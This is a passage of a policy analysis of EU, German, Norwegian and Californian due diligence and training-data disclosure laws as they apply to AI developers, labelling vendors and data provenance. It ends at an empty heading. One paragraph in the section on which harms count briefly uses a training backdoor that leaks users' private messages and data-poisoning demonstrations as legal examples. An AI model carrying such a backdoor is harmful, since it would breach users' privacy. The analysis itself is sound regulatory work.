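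These figures don't include Anthropic's actual EU share, but about a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's stock market filing. If that proportion held in 2026, the EU would need to supply only 16% of Anthropic's foreign sales.

About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google. The directive defines turnover by reference to a company's accounting rules, and it isn't obvious whether a sale through Amazon's cloud to a customer in Munich counts as Anthropic's turnover in the EU. If partner sales made up the same share in 2026 and none of them counted, Anthropic would need to make nearly 10% of its other sales in the EU to meet the turnover threshold, which it very likely would.

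The developer Mistral is based in Paris, so the directive applies to it only if it employs more than 5,000 people, however much it sells. France's duty of vigilance law wouldn't fill the gap, since it also has a headcount threshold. If a French and an American developer each had 2,000 employees and sold €2 billion of services a year, all in the EU, the directive would cover only the American one. In principle, the American developer could escape the directive by moving its parent company to an EU country, though tax and investors would probably matter more to that decision.

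In the recitals to Omnibus I, the European Union justified the higher thresholds by arguing that the largest companies have the most influence over their value chains, the greatest impact on human rights and the most resources for due diligence. Headcount may be a reasonable proxy for these three things in clothing or car manufacturing, but it is a poor one in AI because a developer with a small staff can earn billions and direct the work of thousands of people through vendors.

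The employee threshold also rewards outsourcing. The directive counts temporary agency workers and other people in non-standard employment if they qualify as workers under EU case law, but it doesn't add a vendor's staff to its customer's total. A European developer could therefore go over the limit by hiring 4,000 labellers directly, but not by buying the same work from a contractor, even though only the second arrangement creates a supply chain to examine.

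A turnover threshold can also miss developers whose models are widely used in the EU. A foreign company that gives its model away for download earns little or nothing from it in the EU, even if thousands of European companies build on that model. The directive would cover the company only if it or its group made enough money in the EU from something else.

The thresholds may change again. By July 2031 the Commission must report on whether to bring back the original limits of 1,000 employees and €450 million, and whether high-risk sectors need their own approach.

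### The German, Norwegian and Californian tests

Germany's LkSG is already in force and covers services as well as goods, but it applies only to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. Johnston found that Google and Microsoft met this threshold, with more than 2,500 and about 3,000 employees there in the latest figures he could cite. OpenAI and Anthropic did not, and OpenAI had only announced plans for its first German office in early 2025. A developer can therefore serve millions of German users and avoid the Act by keeping its staff elsewhere. Johnston considers this a limitation but acknowledges that lawmakers may have intended it, to limit the Act's reach abroad.

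If Germany adopts the narrower EU rules, as its governing coalition has agreed to do, a German company with 2,000 employees would no longer be covered, while an American developer with no German office could come under German supervision, even though the LkSG never covered it. Under the directive, if a foreign company has a branch in only one member state, that state supervises it. If it has no branch, or branches in several states, the state where it earns the most does.

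Norway's size threshold is much lower. Its Transparency Act, in force since 2022, applies to companies that meet two of three conditions: revenue above 70 million kroner (roughly €6 million), a balance sheet above 35 million kroner, and an average of 50 full-time employees. A foreign company must also be liable to tax under Norwegian law, which generally requires a fixed place of business in Norway, such as a branch or an office. Johnston concluded that the Act covered Google and Microsoft, which have offices in Norway, but apparently not OpenAI or Anthropic, which sold their services in Norway without an office there.

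The Norwegian Act requires companies to carry out due diligence, publish an annual account, and provide information to anyone who asks for it in writing. The last requirement is unusual and would be valuable for training transparency. A data worker in Nairobi or a journalist could in principle write to Google about its labelling vendors.

California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 has the opposite problem. It applies to retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide receipts above $100 million, so a large developer that also sells devices can easily qualify. But the required disclosure covers only the "direct supply chain for tangible goods offered for sale". The Act therefore requires Google to report on its phones but not on its models.

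Johnston considers whether a court might read the Act more broadly, for instance by treating the creation of an AI service as manufacturing or the sale of access to a model as a sale of tangible goods. He thinks the Act's history weighs against this reading, because California already had hundreds of technology service companies in 2010 and the legislature still wrote a law about goods. US import bans on products of forced labour present the same difficulty, since they apply to "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise".

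Even where a law covers the developer, it may reveal little about training. Microsoft assesses its compliance with laws including the German and Norwegian Acts in its annual supply chain report, and Google says in its own report that it bases its supplier policies on the UN and OECD standards. Yet Google refused to tell SOMO which annotation services it used. Johnston accepts that cloud companies that carry out due diligence can reduce the harm behind the chips and data centres they rent to AI developers, but still sees a need for due diligence on the software side, where the labelling happens.

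### Which steps of training count

Under the CSDDD, a company must examine its own operations, those of its subsidiaries, and those of business partners in its chain of activities. The upstream part of that chain covers the "activities of a company's upstream business partners related to the production of goods" and to its services. These include design, sourcing, manufacture, supply and "the development of the product or the service". The downstream part covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a product by partners acting "for the company or on behalf of the company".

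A direct business partner is an entity with a commercial agreement with the company relating to its operations, products or services. An indirect partner has no such agreement but "performs business operations" related to them. Johnston emphasises that the upstream definition explicitly includes services, and concludes that it covers both the hardware and the software behind an AI model. That seems right, but the harder cases depend on who counts as a business partner.

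A labelling vendor is plainly a direct business partner, because it has a contract with the developer and supplies part of what goes into the product. Its subcontractor is an indirect partner. Before Omnibus I passed, BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, described a due diligence duty that would have covered suppliers only if they were direct partners. The final version kept indirect partners within the duty. However, if a company finds that harm is equally likely or equally severe in several areas, it may start with those that involve direct partners, so a vendor's subcontractors could still be examined last.

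Licensed data is nearly as simple. A newspaper or forum operator that sells its archive has a commercial agreement with the developer, and the archive resembles a raw material, so the duty covers harm that the licensor causes in supplying it, such as selling members' private messages. The members, who are not partners, are more likely to be "stakeholders", a term that includes people whose rights the company's products or operations could directly affect, and their legitimate representatives.

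The chain of activities is very short for scraped pages. A website's owner has no commercial agreement with the crawler's operator. A newspaper performs business operations, but it would be a stretch to call them related to a model whose developer copied its articles without asking. A hobbyist who posts recipes performs no business operations. The developer therefore has no duty to look into how the website's owner treats its staff, and probably shouldn't have one.

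Crawling is part of the developer's own operations. If its crawler collects medical details, the developer has to consider the harm to the people those details describe, just as a factory owner has to consider smoke from the factory's chimney. The classification is less clear when the data comes from an outside archive such as Common Crawl. A nonprofit that gives data away may have no commercial agreement with the developer, though one could argue that it is an indirect partner. Either way, filtering the archive and training on it are part of the developer's own operations.

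For synthetic data, the reach of due diligence depends heavily on contracts. A developer that generates examples with its own model is acting within its own operations, and the people who labelled data for that model years ago may have no current connection with the developer. If it pays for another company's model, that company is a direct business partner, and the labelling vendors behind the model are arguably indirect ones. A developer that buys synthetic data could therefore have more people to consider than one that makes its own. It is less clear whether the supplier of a downloaded model counts as a business partner, because a free standard licence may not amount to a commercial agreement.

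Fine-tuning by customers falls outside the definition. A hospital that trains a model further on its own records is not distributing, transporting or storing the product on the developer's behalf. If the developer runs the fine-tuning on its own computers as a paid service, its share of the work is part of its own operations, so it would have to consider what happens to the patients' data. A cloud company that resells the model comes closer to meeting the downstream part of the definition, provided that a model on a remote server counts as a "product". That part, unlike the upstream part, does not mention services.

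| Step | Position under the CSDDD | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling vendor | Direct business partner | Yes |
| Vendor's subcontractor | Indirect business partner | Yes, though it may get a low priority |
| Licensed archive | Licensor is a direct business partner | Yes, for harm in supplying the archive |
| Scraped pages | No business partner; collection is the developer's own operation | Only to the collection and use of the pages |
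| Synthetic data from the developer's own model | Own operation | Yes, but perhaps not to the older model's workers |
| Synthetic data from another company's paid service | Provider is a direct business partner | Yes, and arguably to the provider's vendors |
| Downloaded model | Depends on whether the licence is a commercial agreement | Uncertain |
| Resale through a cloud company | Distribution on the developer's behalf | Yes, if the hosted model is a product |
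| Fine-tuning by a customer | Downstream, but not distribution, transport or storage | No, except to work the developer does itself |

The German wording might produce different answers, because the LkSG defines a supply chain as including "all steps in Germany and abroad that are necessary" to make a company's products or provide its services. A lawyer could therefore argue that gathering text from the web is part of the supply chain even though nobody signed a contract. This definition is the more useful starting point for a drafter who wants to cover data as well as labour.

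### Which harms count

The CSDDD covers an adverse human rights impact only if it results from an abuse of a right listed in the directive's annex, or of certain other rights in the treaties the annex names.

Working conditions are the clearest match. The annex covers a fair wage, safe and healthy working conditions, reasonable limits on hours, and the freedom to form a union without retaliation. It requires an adequate living wage for employees and "an adequate living income for self-employed workers", which matters in an industry that treats so many people as contractors. Most of the data workers in WageIndicator's Kenyan survey would count as adequately paid under a minimum-wage test but underpaid under a living-wage standard like the annex's.

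The annex does not mention psychological injury, but it would be strange to exclude it from "safe and healthy working conditions". BSR lists exposure to harmful content among the risks for companies that rely on content moderators and data enrichment workers (people who label and check data).

The annex also bans "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. This covers private footage that a vendor's staff have to watch, and intrusive monitoring of the staff themselves. Whether it covers web scraping is more debatable, because a developer could argue that copying a public page is neither arbitrary nor unlawful. A supervisor would then have to decide whether the copying was lawful under data protection law before deciding whether due diligence should have prevented it. Images of child sexual abuse are clearly covered, because the annex separately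 protects children from all forms of sexual exploitation and abuse.

The annex does not list copyright, but authors may still be able to rely on the directive. It also covers abuse of an unlisted human right if one of the named treaties protects that right, a company can abuse it, the abuse directly impairs an interest that the treaty protects, and the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk. One of those treaties, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, gives authors a right to protection of their moral and material interests in their work. A novelist could therefore argue that training on a pirated copy abuses that right. The argument would help individual authors more than the publishers and picture agencies that own many of the copyrights. Supervisors may also be reluctant to use a human rights directive to decide a question that copyright courts have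 not yet settled.

Model safety fits the law worst. The annex contains no right to a reliable AI system, so a flaw from training matters only if it leads to the abuse of some other right. A backdoor that made a model reveal users' private messages would involve the right to privacy, but one that made it write gibberish would involve nothing in the annex, however serious the security failure behind it. Published demonstrations of data poisoning make the foreseeability condition for unlisted rights easier to satisfy, but the developer would still have to foresee a risk to a particular right.

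BSR takes a broader view, treating the design of an AI system, including how the design handles biased results and privacy breaches, as part of a developer's own operations. A developer would then have to examine its training methods for harm to users, whether or not the downstream definition covers what those users do. This interpretation is sensible, but it does not add any rights to the annex. The recitals to Omnibus I also place specific obligations under product safety law outside the directive and describe due diligence as a complement to that law. A drafter who wants records of fine-tuning data for safety reasons therefore cannot rely on the existing list of harms.

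### Coverage through a developer's customers

A law that does not cover a developer may still cover the companies that buy from it. Johnston's main example is the German insurer Allianz, whose employees use a customised version of ChatGPT in their daily work. If the tool is "necessary" for Allianz to provide its services, OpenAI's supply chain becomes part of Allianz's under the LkSG. Johnston thinks a court would probably find it necessary, because Allianz has said that the tool makes employees significantly more productive and improves communication with customers. Volkswagen may have a similar duty, since it has built ChatGPT into its cars.

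The Volkswagen example is more convincing than the Allianz one, because the AI service is part of what the customer buys. Allianz sold insurance for more than a century without a chatbot, and a court could decide that a tool that speeds up office work is useful but not necessary. The CSDDD's wording is more favourable to Johnston's argument, because it only requires a partner's activities to be "related to" the company's goods or services.

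Either way, the customer may not investigate far down its supply chain. A carmaker that buys cobalt, steel and rubber can put those risks well ahead of any to the people who ranked a chatbot's answers. It also has less leverage over the labelling vendor than the developer does. Volkswagen can question OpenAI and threaten to choose another supplier, but it has no contract with the vendor. Under Omnibus I, it would have to justify even those questions as necessary, and the limits would be tighter if the developer has fewer than 5,000 employees.

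Johnston also thinks developers are unlikely to stop selling to businesses because customers' questions have become too expensive to answer. Anthropic's revenue supports his view. Eastmoney reports that subscriptions brought in less than 20% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so the company presumably depends heavily on businesses that pay for access to its models. A developer in that position has good reason to answer a large customer's questions, particularly if several large customers send the same ones.

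### What Omnibus I changed in Johnston's analysis

Johnston compared the laws on how closely they follow the OECD's guidance, how many AI companies they cover, and how enforceable they are. The UN and OECD standards rate best on the first two criteria but badly on enforceability, because they aren't binding. He rates the German Act as highly enforceable but fairly poor on coverage, Norway's as similarly enforceable with moderate coverage, and California's as very low on coverage. In his comparison, the CSDDD is the best compromise, with good alignment with the OECD's guidance, moderately high coverage and moderate enforceability.

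He was writing before Omnibus I, when the directive's thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and he already considered the turnover figure "quite high". Omnibus I more than tripled that figure and raised the employee threshold fivefold, so his rating for coverage now looks generous, especially for European developers. The change also weakens indirect coverage, because the directive no longer requires European customers with between 1,000 and 5,000 employees to ask about the AI they buy. Allianz and Volkswagen are large enough to remain covered.

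Johnston's prediction that the directive would soon apply to OpenAI and Anthropic has held up much better, at least for Anthropic. The turnover threshold rose by a factor of 3.3, but Anthropic's second-quarter revenue rose almost fifteenfold in a year, from $787 million to more than $11.5 billion, according to Morningstar. Johnston had cited a company projection of up to $34.5 billion for all of 2027, and Anthropic had nearly reached that amount by the end of September 2026.

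His reading of the activities also still holds, because Omnibus I did not change the definitions of business partner and chain of activities. His rating of German enforcement is out of date, since the government has told its regulator to pursue only serious violations.

Johnston wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to be fully complying with its pending obligations under the directive. OpenAI had a supplier code of conduct, dated October 2023, but published no meaningful data on whether suppliers followed it, such as the number of incidents it had dealt with. Anthropic had no readily apparent code. Johnston expected both companies to expand their due diligence and reporting within a year or two, because he took July 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. Omnibus I postponed that deadline by two years, which undermines his conclusion about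 compliance.

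## Comparing existing training-data disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and a California law, AB 2013, has required one since January 2026. A new due diligence law would add little but paperwork if it made developers report the same facts in a third format, so its drafters need to know what the existing summaries cover and how much developers have disclosed in them.

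### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even one that gives its model away. It has no employee threshold, so Mistral must comply even though the CSDDD may never cover it. The developer must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

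The template is an annex to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the notice, a summary could help authors enforce their copyright, ordinary people exercise their data protection rights, and researchers study a model's limitations. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but the developer does not have to reveal which data it used at which stage.

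The developer also does not have to disclose what share of the data came from each source. For each type of data, such as text or images, it picks a size range for the total from all sources. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the top range has no upper limit. A reader can't tell whether licensed newspapers supplied 1% of a model's text or 30%.

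The required detail depends on the source. For public datasets compiled by other organisations, the developer must name the large ones and describe the rest in general terms. A text dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the text from public datasets, so no more than 33 can qualify. A developer that used 50 text datasets of equal size wouldn't have to name any, since each would make up 2%. Developers may not split a dataset to get below the threshold.

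The template requires the most detail about pages that the developer's own crawler collects. The developer has to name the crawler, describe how it deals with robots.txt files and paywalls, give the dates of collection, and list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that crawled 5 million domains would list 500,000. The list would probably include the big newspapers and forums but leave out most hobbyist sites, which hold too little text. The Commission recommends that developers tell the owner of an unlisted site, on request, whether they used it, but does not require them to.

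A developer can also avoid listing domains by taking the same pages from Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset. A site owner could search that archive, but would need to know which of its many snapshots the developer used.

The developer states whether it used licensed data and, if so, ticks the types. The European Commission argues that rightsholders already know about the licensing agreements because they are parties to them. That is convincing for a newspaper, but not for the members of a forum whose operator sold their posts. For datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers, the developer gives names only if they are already public.

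In the section on user data, the developer answers yes or no to whether it trained on users' interactions with the model and whether it trained on their interactions with its other products, which it also describes. For synthetic data, the developer names each general-purpose model on the market that generated it and links to that model's summary. It describes unreleased models in general terms. These links could let a reader trace a derived model back through several generations. However, the developer can leave out models that only cleaned or enriched data, for instance by captioning images, so the summary may omit a model whose traits the new one has picked up.

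Human labelling comes under "other sources of data", alongside scanned books. The category includes human feedback for reinforcement learning and datasets labelled by people the developer commissioned. The developer describes these sources in its own words, and no field covers the vendor's name, the country where people did the work, or their pay and hours.

The last part of the template covers measures to remove illegal content and to respect opt-outs from text and data mining. This part accompanies a separate duty to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), questions remain about which machine-readable opt-outs count beyond robots.txt and whether the policy must cover training outside the EU, although one of the Act's recitals indicates that it must.

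### Modified models

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the new model's "provider", the Act's term for the company responsible for it, if the change is large enough under separate Commission guidelines. It must then publish its own summary, covering only the data used for the modification. The summary names the original model and links to that model's summary if there is one.

This spares a small company from reconstructing a training run it had no part in, but it also makes a derived model's record depend on the original developer's. A developer that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary, and may leave gaps if it explains why the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve. Until that deadline, a company can meet its own duty by pointing to a model that has no summary.

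In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found that Hugging Face, which hosts and builds open models, had developed its small SmolLM3 model from an earlier one but gave no details of that earlier model in its summary. They assumed that the earlier model predated the deadline and did not mark the company down, though they were unsure how the law should apply.

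A developer that continues to train its own model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference.

### Documentation for regulators

The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can demand but the public cannot see. It covers the training methods and main design choices, the type and origin of the data, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and the computing power used. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, developers must also describe how they adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning. An inspector investigating emergent misalignment would find this documentation more useful than the public summary.

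Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code's standard documentation form has a field for how the developer obtained and selected data, including the methods and resources it used for annotation. This field is the closest that the Act's documents come to covering the conditions of data workers. A developer might well describe its labelling vendors there, but it could also describe its software and quality checks without mentioning wages.

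Free, open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation if they do not pose systemic risk. They still need a public summary.

### What developers have published

Developers were slow to respond to the new duty. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty took effect, and described the data only briefly in the accompanying document. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found similar passages from Google and Mistral later that year, and considered none of them close to the detail the template required. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, and a document from Microsoft that resembled the template without claiming to follow it. Asked whether it had used public data to train the model, the company had written that "Microsoft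 follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Most large developers published summaries by August, when enforcement began. Among these, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The companies' other answers were often vaguer than the template requires.

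| Field | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, no snapshot named | Common Crawl, no snapshot named; unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Licensed data | Ticked "Other", an option it had added | Yes, text and images |
| Crawler and dates | GPTBot, about 2018 to December 2025 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Most relevant domains | Types of site, such as patent and research repositories | Types of site, and endings such as .com and .org |
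| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions that users shared; employees' use of internal models |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models | Types of model, no names |
| Other sources | Data from OpenAI and its vendors, including work by experienced professionals | Physical texts that it had acquired |

Neither company listed any websites. The field requires names such as "example.com" and suggests a downloadable file, so ".com" seems inadequate as an answer. In the companies' defence, the Commission's notice repeatedly describes the domain list as a summary in narrative form.

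OpenAI's answers about users are also confusing. It denied training GPT-5.5 on interactions with the model, but acknowledged training on interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT. It may have meant that nobody had used GPT-5.5 before it was trained, which would make both answers accurate. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer would still wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained on ChatGPT conversations.

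The summaries contain almost no information about labelling. OpenAI mentioned "our vendors" without naming them or describing their work. Anthropic acknowledged using "preference data" in reinforcement learning but did not say whose preferences they were. It had disclosed more about its Claude 4 models, listing "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its data sources in a passage reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. If Anthropic also used such services for Claude Opus 5, it disclosed less about them in a legally required summary than in its own report on the earlier models.

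The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, now grades the summaries using the method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed. Assessors give each of 242 items full, half or no marks, weight important items more heavily, and calculate separate scores for transparency and usefulness. The summary for GPT-5.5 scored 67.6% for transparency and 47.5% for usefulness in AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), which assessed a version from June. The summary for Claude Opus 5 scored 56.5% and 48.9% in AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Both summaries scored only 24.1% for usefulness on crawled data.

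These grades are a good guide to which fields a developer filled in properly, but a less reliable measure of how much a reader learns. The section on private datasets scored 100% for usefulness in both summaries, although the companies disclosed next to nothing in it. The image developer Bria earned an A for usefulness with a summary that reported training only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The method also counts optional fields as compulsory, so a low grade does not prove a breach. In the original study, one researcher scored each summary and a second checked the scores with the first, so their agreement is weak evidence that independent assessors would agree.

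The lab's factual findings are harder to dismiss. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no developer had named the websites it crawled, most of those using Common Crawl had not specified a version, and Mistral had not identified its crawler. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing images of child sexual abuse. Some summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its links on a general help page about the AI Act, not in its model documentation.

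By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that appeared to need one but lacked one. As a rough measure, summaries made up 66% of the combined total in August and 63% in December, so developers were releasing models about as fast as they were documenting them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, hardly better than its predecessors. The best grades went mostly to small, open projects, such as the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, which received an A and an A+. Apertus shows that a developer can complete the template thoroughly, but a frontier developer with more commercial data and more lawsuits has stronger reasons not to.

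### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published a summary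 or had not answered its informal questions. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and can be fined if it still does not reply.

A reform known as the AI omnibus, separate from Omnibus I, has postponed other parts of the AI Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. The Commission also opened channels for complaints from the public and for whistleblowers, so a labelling vendor's employee who knew that a summary was false could report it there.

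The AI Office will check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check individual works or whether specific content was in the training data. It could easily object to an answer as vague as ".com", but it would find it much harder to notice that a developer had removed one embarrassing domain from a list of 500,000. The Office can demand documents or access to the model, but it would still depend on the developer's own records to check such a list.

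### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of generative AI that is publicly available to people in California, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that these include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, whether collection is continuing, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information. The summary must also cover the number and types of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, how it cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The law counts fine-tuning data as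 training data.

Some of these questions are more direct than those in the EU template, which has no box for personal information or copyright. But a developer that trains on the public web can answer yes on both without telling readers anything they could not have guessed. AB 2013 also lacks equivalents of the EU's domain list, its 3% threshold for naming datasets and its links between models. A developer that followed the EU template properly would have most of the material for its Californian summary, but one that had only followed AB 2013 would not have most of what the EU template requires.

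In January, PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that the first postings from OpenAI and Anthropic were general, in keeping with the law's phrase "high-level summary," and did not give details about particular datasets. The statute makes this easy because it does not define how much detail such a summary needs.

The law remains in force while xAI challenges it on constitutional grounds. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, and xAI appealed. CAIDP, a group that supports the law, said in July on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected the appeals court to rule later in the year.

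### What developers disclose overall

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their models, whether or not a law requires it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest. Companies were particularly secretive about training data and computing power.

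The fall probably exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised the 100 indicators and set a higher standard for several of them. It also scored xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, including the two lowest scorers. The index came out in December 2025, too early to reflect the summaries that developers published under threat of EU fines.

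A company can do well on the index but neglect the compulsory EU summary, or complete the summary passably and disclose little else. IBM leads the index, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find an EU summary for any of the four IBM models on its list. The summary for xAI's Grok 4.5 received a C for usefulness, better than the D+ for GPT-6 Astra. A regulator that relied on completed summaries alone would miss how open each company is in general.

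### Where a new duty would add something

The AI Act and AB 2013 already require general descriptions of data sources, so a due diligence law would add little by requiring another. But neither of these existing laws requires much information about labelling vendors or the people who work for them.

| Item | AI Act: public summary | AI Act: documentation for regulators | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
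| Data origin | Yes, in most detail for crawled pages | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| Vendor identity | No field for labelling vendors | Not expressly | Only if the vendor counts as a source of the data |
| Working conditions | No | No, though the Code's form covers annotation methods and resources | No |
| Fine-tuning steps | Data only, combined with data from other stages | Yes, in most detail for models posing systemic risk | Data only |
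| Independent audit | No | No | No |

The Commission could fill one of these gaps without a new law. It has said it will revise the template if experience shows a need, and it could replace the free description of human labelling with fields for the vendor, country and type of task. That would be consistent with Article 53, which concerns the content used for training, because a vendor's identity is part of where the content came from. Wages and working hours are much harder to describe as training content, so a requirement to disclose them would need a different legal basis, which a due diligence law could provide.

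## Tracing data, vendors and fine-tuning steps

A developer can report what its data workers earn only if it knows who they are. It signs contracts with a few labelling vendors, but those vendors can subcontract the work, and much of the other training material comes without a contract. To comply with a due diligence law, the developer would first have to map its pipeline and identify the parts it cannot trace.

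### Working backwards from the model

It is easiest to start with the finished model and work backward through every training run that contributed to it, ending at the first pretraining run. For each run, engineers record the starting version of the model, the batches of data, the settings, and the resulting version. Developers need much of this information anyway to repeat a run or find a fault in it. The engineers then link each batch to its source and supplier.

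The list has to include the smaller models that help with training. Sama's workers in Kenya produced labels used to train a detector, which OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. An engineer who traced only the language model's training text would have missed Sama. Reward models present the same difficulty, because people's rankings of answers train the reward model, which then helps train the model that the public uses.

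The finance department can help check the map. If the developer paid a vendor but no batch carries that vendor's name, or if a commissioned batch has no invoice, somebody has to explain why.

A developer can usually trace a web page only to an address and a date. It can record both, along with the site's robots.txt file from that day, but the page may not name its author or may reproduce someone else's work. Removing duplicates can also hide a source. If the same article is in a licensed archive and on a pirate site, the software keeps one copy and deletes the other. If it keeps the licensed copy and doesn't log the deletion, nobody can later see that the developer also collected the pirated one.

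Records of where labelled data came from can also have gaps. A task platform tracks accounts, but several people can share an account, or one person can sell it to another. A data worker can also paste in a chatbot's answer, so a batch recorded by the developer as human work may be partly synthetic.

The longest gaps are in derived models. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can record the exact version by storing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. That identifies the starting model but reveals nothing about how its developer made it. If each developer in a chain of n models independently passes on complete records with probability p, the last one can trace the whole chain with probability

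p^n

If each developer had an 80% chance of fully documenting its model, a chain of five models would be fully traceable only about a third of the time. The gaps that Hugging Face and Anthropic left in their EU summaries suggest that 80% is optimistic. Technical tests can sometimes show that two models are related, but they can't recover the missing records.

### The labelling market in 2026

Vendors differ in how much they know about the people who do the work. An outsourcing firm with its own office has a payroll and knows who was on shift. A task platform, such as Scale AI's Outlier, distributes jobs online to people it treats as contractors. An expert network recruits doctors, lawyers or programmers for particular projects. Any of these companies can use subcontractors.

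Mercor, an expert network in San Francisco, started in 2023 by making recruitment software. It now sells training data and model evaluations to customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its finances are unusually well documented because *The Information* obtained an internal document, which is summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. Roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, which would be about $410 million for the six months.

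A vendor that earns 90% of its revenue from a handful of AI developers can hardly ignore a demand that they make together. A buyer could also ask how Mercor's forecast would affect contractors' pay. Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter to 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay remains a direct cost, it would have to fall to 44% of revenue or less. Hourly rates could stay the same if Mercor sold more products that need little human work, but they could also fall.

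One such product is the reinforcement learning environment, simulated software in which a model practises tasks. Mercor announced in July that it was buying Deeptune, which designs these environments. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, notes that Mercor's chief executive had backed the startup. A developer that had bought expert feedback from one company and environments from the other would now have a single supplier, so a map of vendors can go out of date within a year. It can also omit the people who design an environment's tasks and decide what counts as success, because the environment arrives as software and a purchasing department might file it with other software licences.

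Mercor's competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI. 茄子 calls Scale the market leader. Surge specialises in experts' rankings of answers, and Handshake recruits through its academic network. Their customers overlap. OpenAI and Google, for example, have bought from both Mercor and Scale.

The data vendor Mercor plans to open an Asian office next year and wants Chinese model developers as clients, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of two competitors, Scale AI and Micro1, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive rejects the accusation that the company helps clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics have a commercial interest, but a provenance record could reasonably state whether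 a developer bought a batch of data exclusively or the vendor can sell it again.

### How one breach reached several developers

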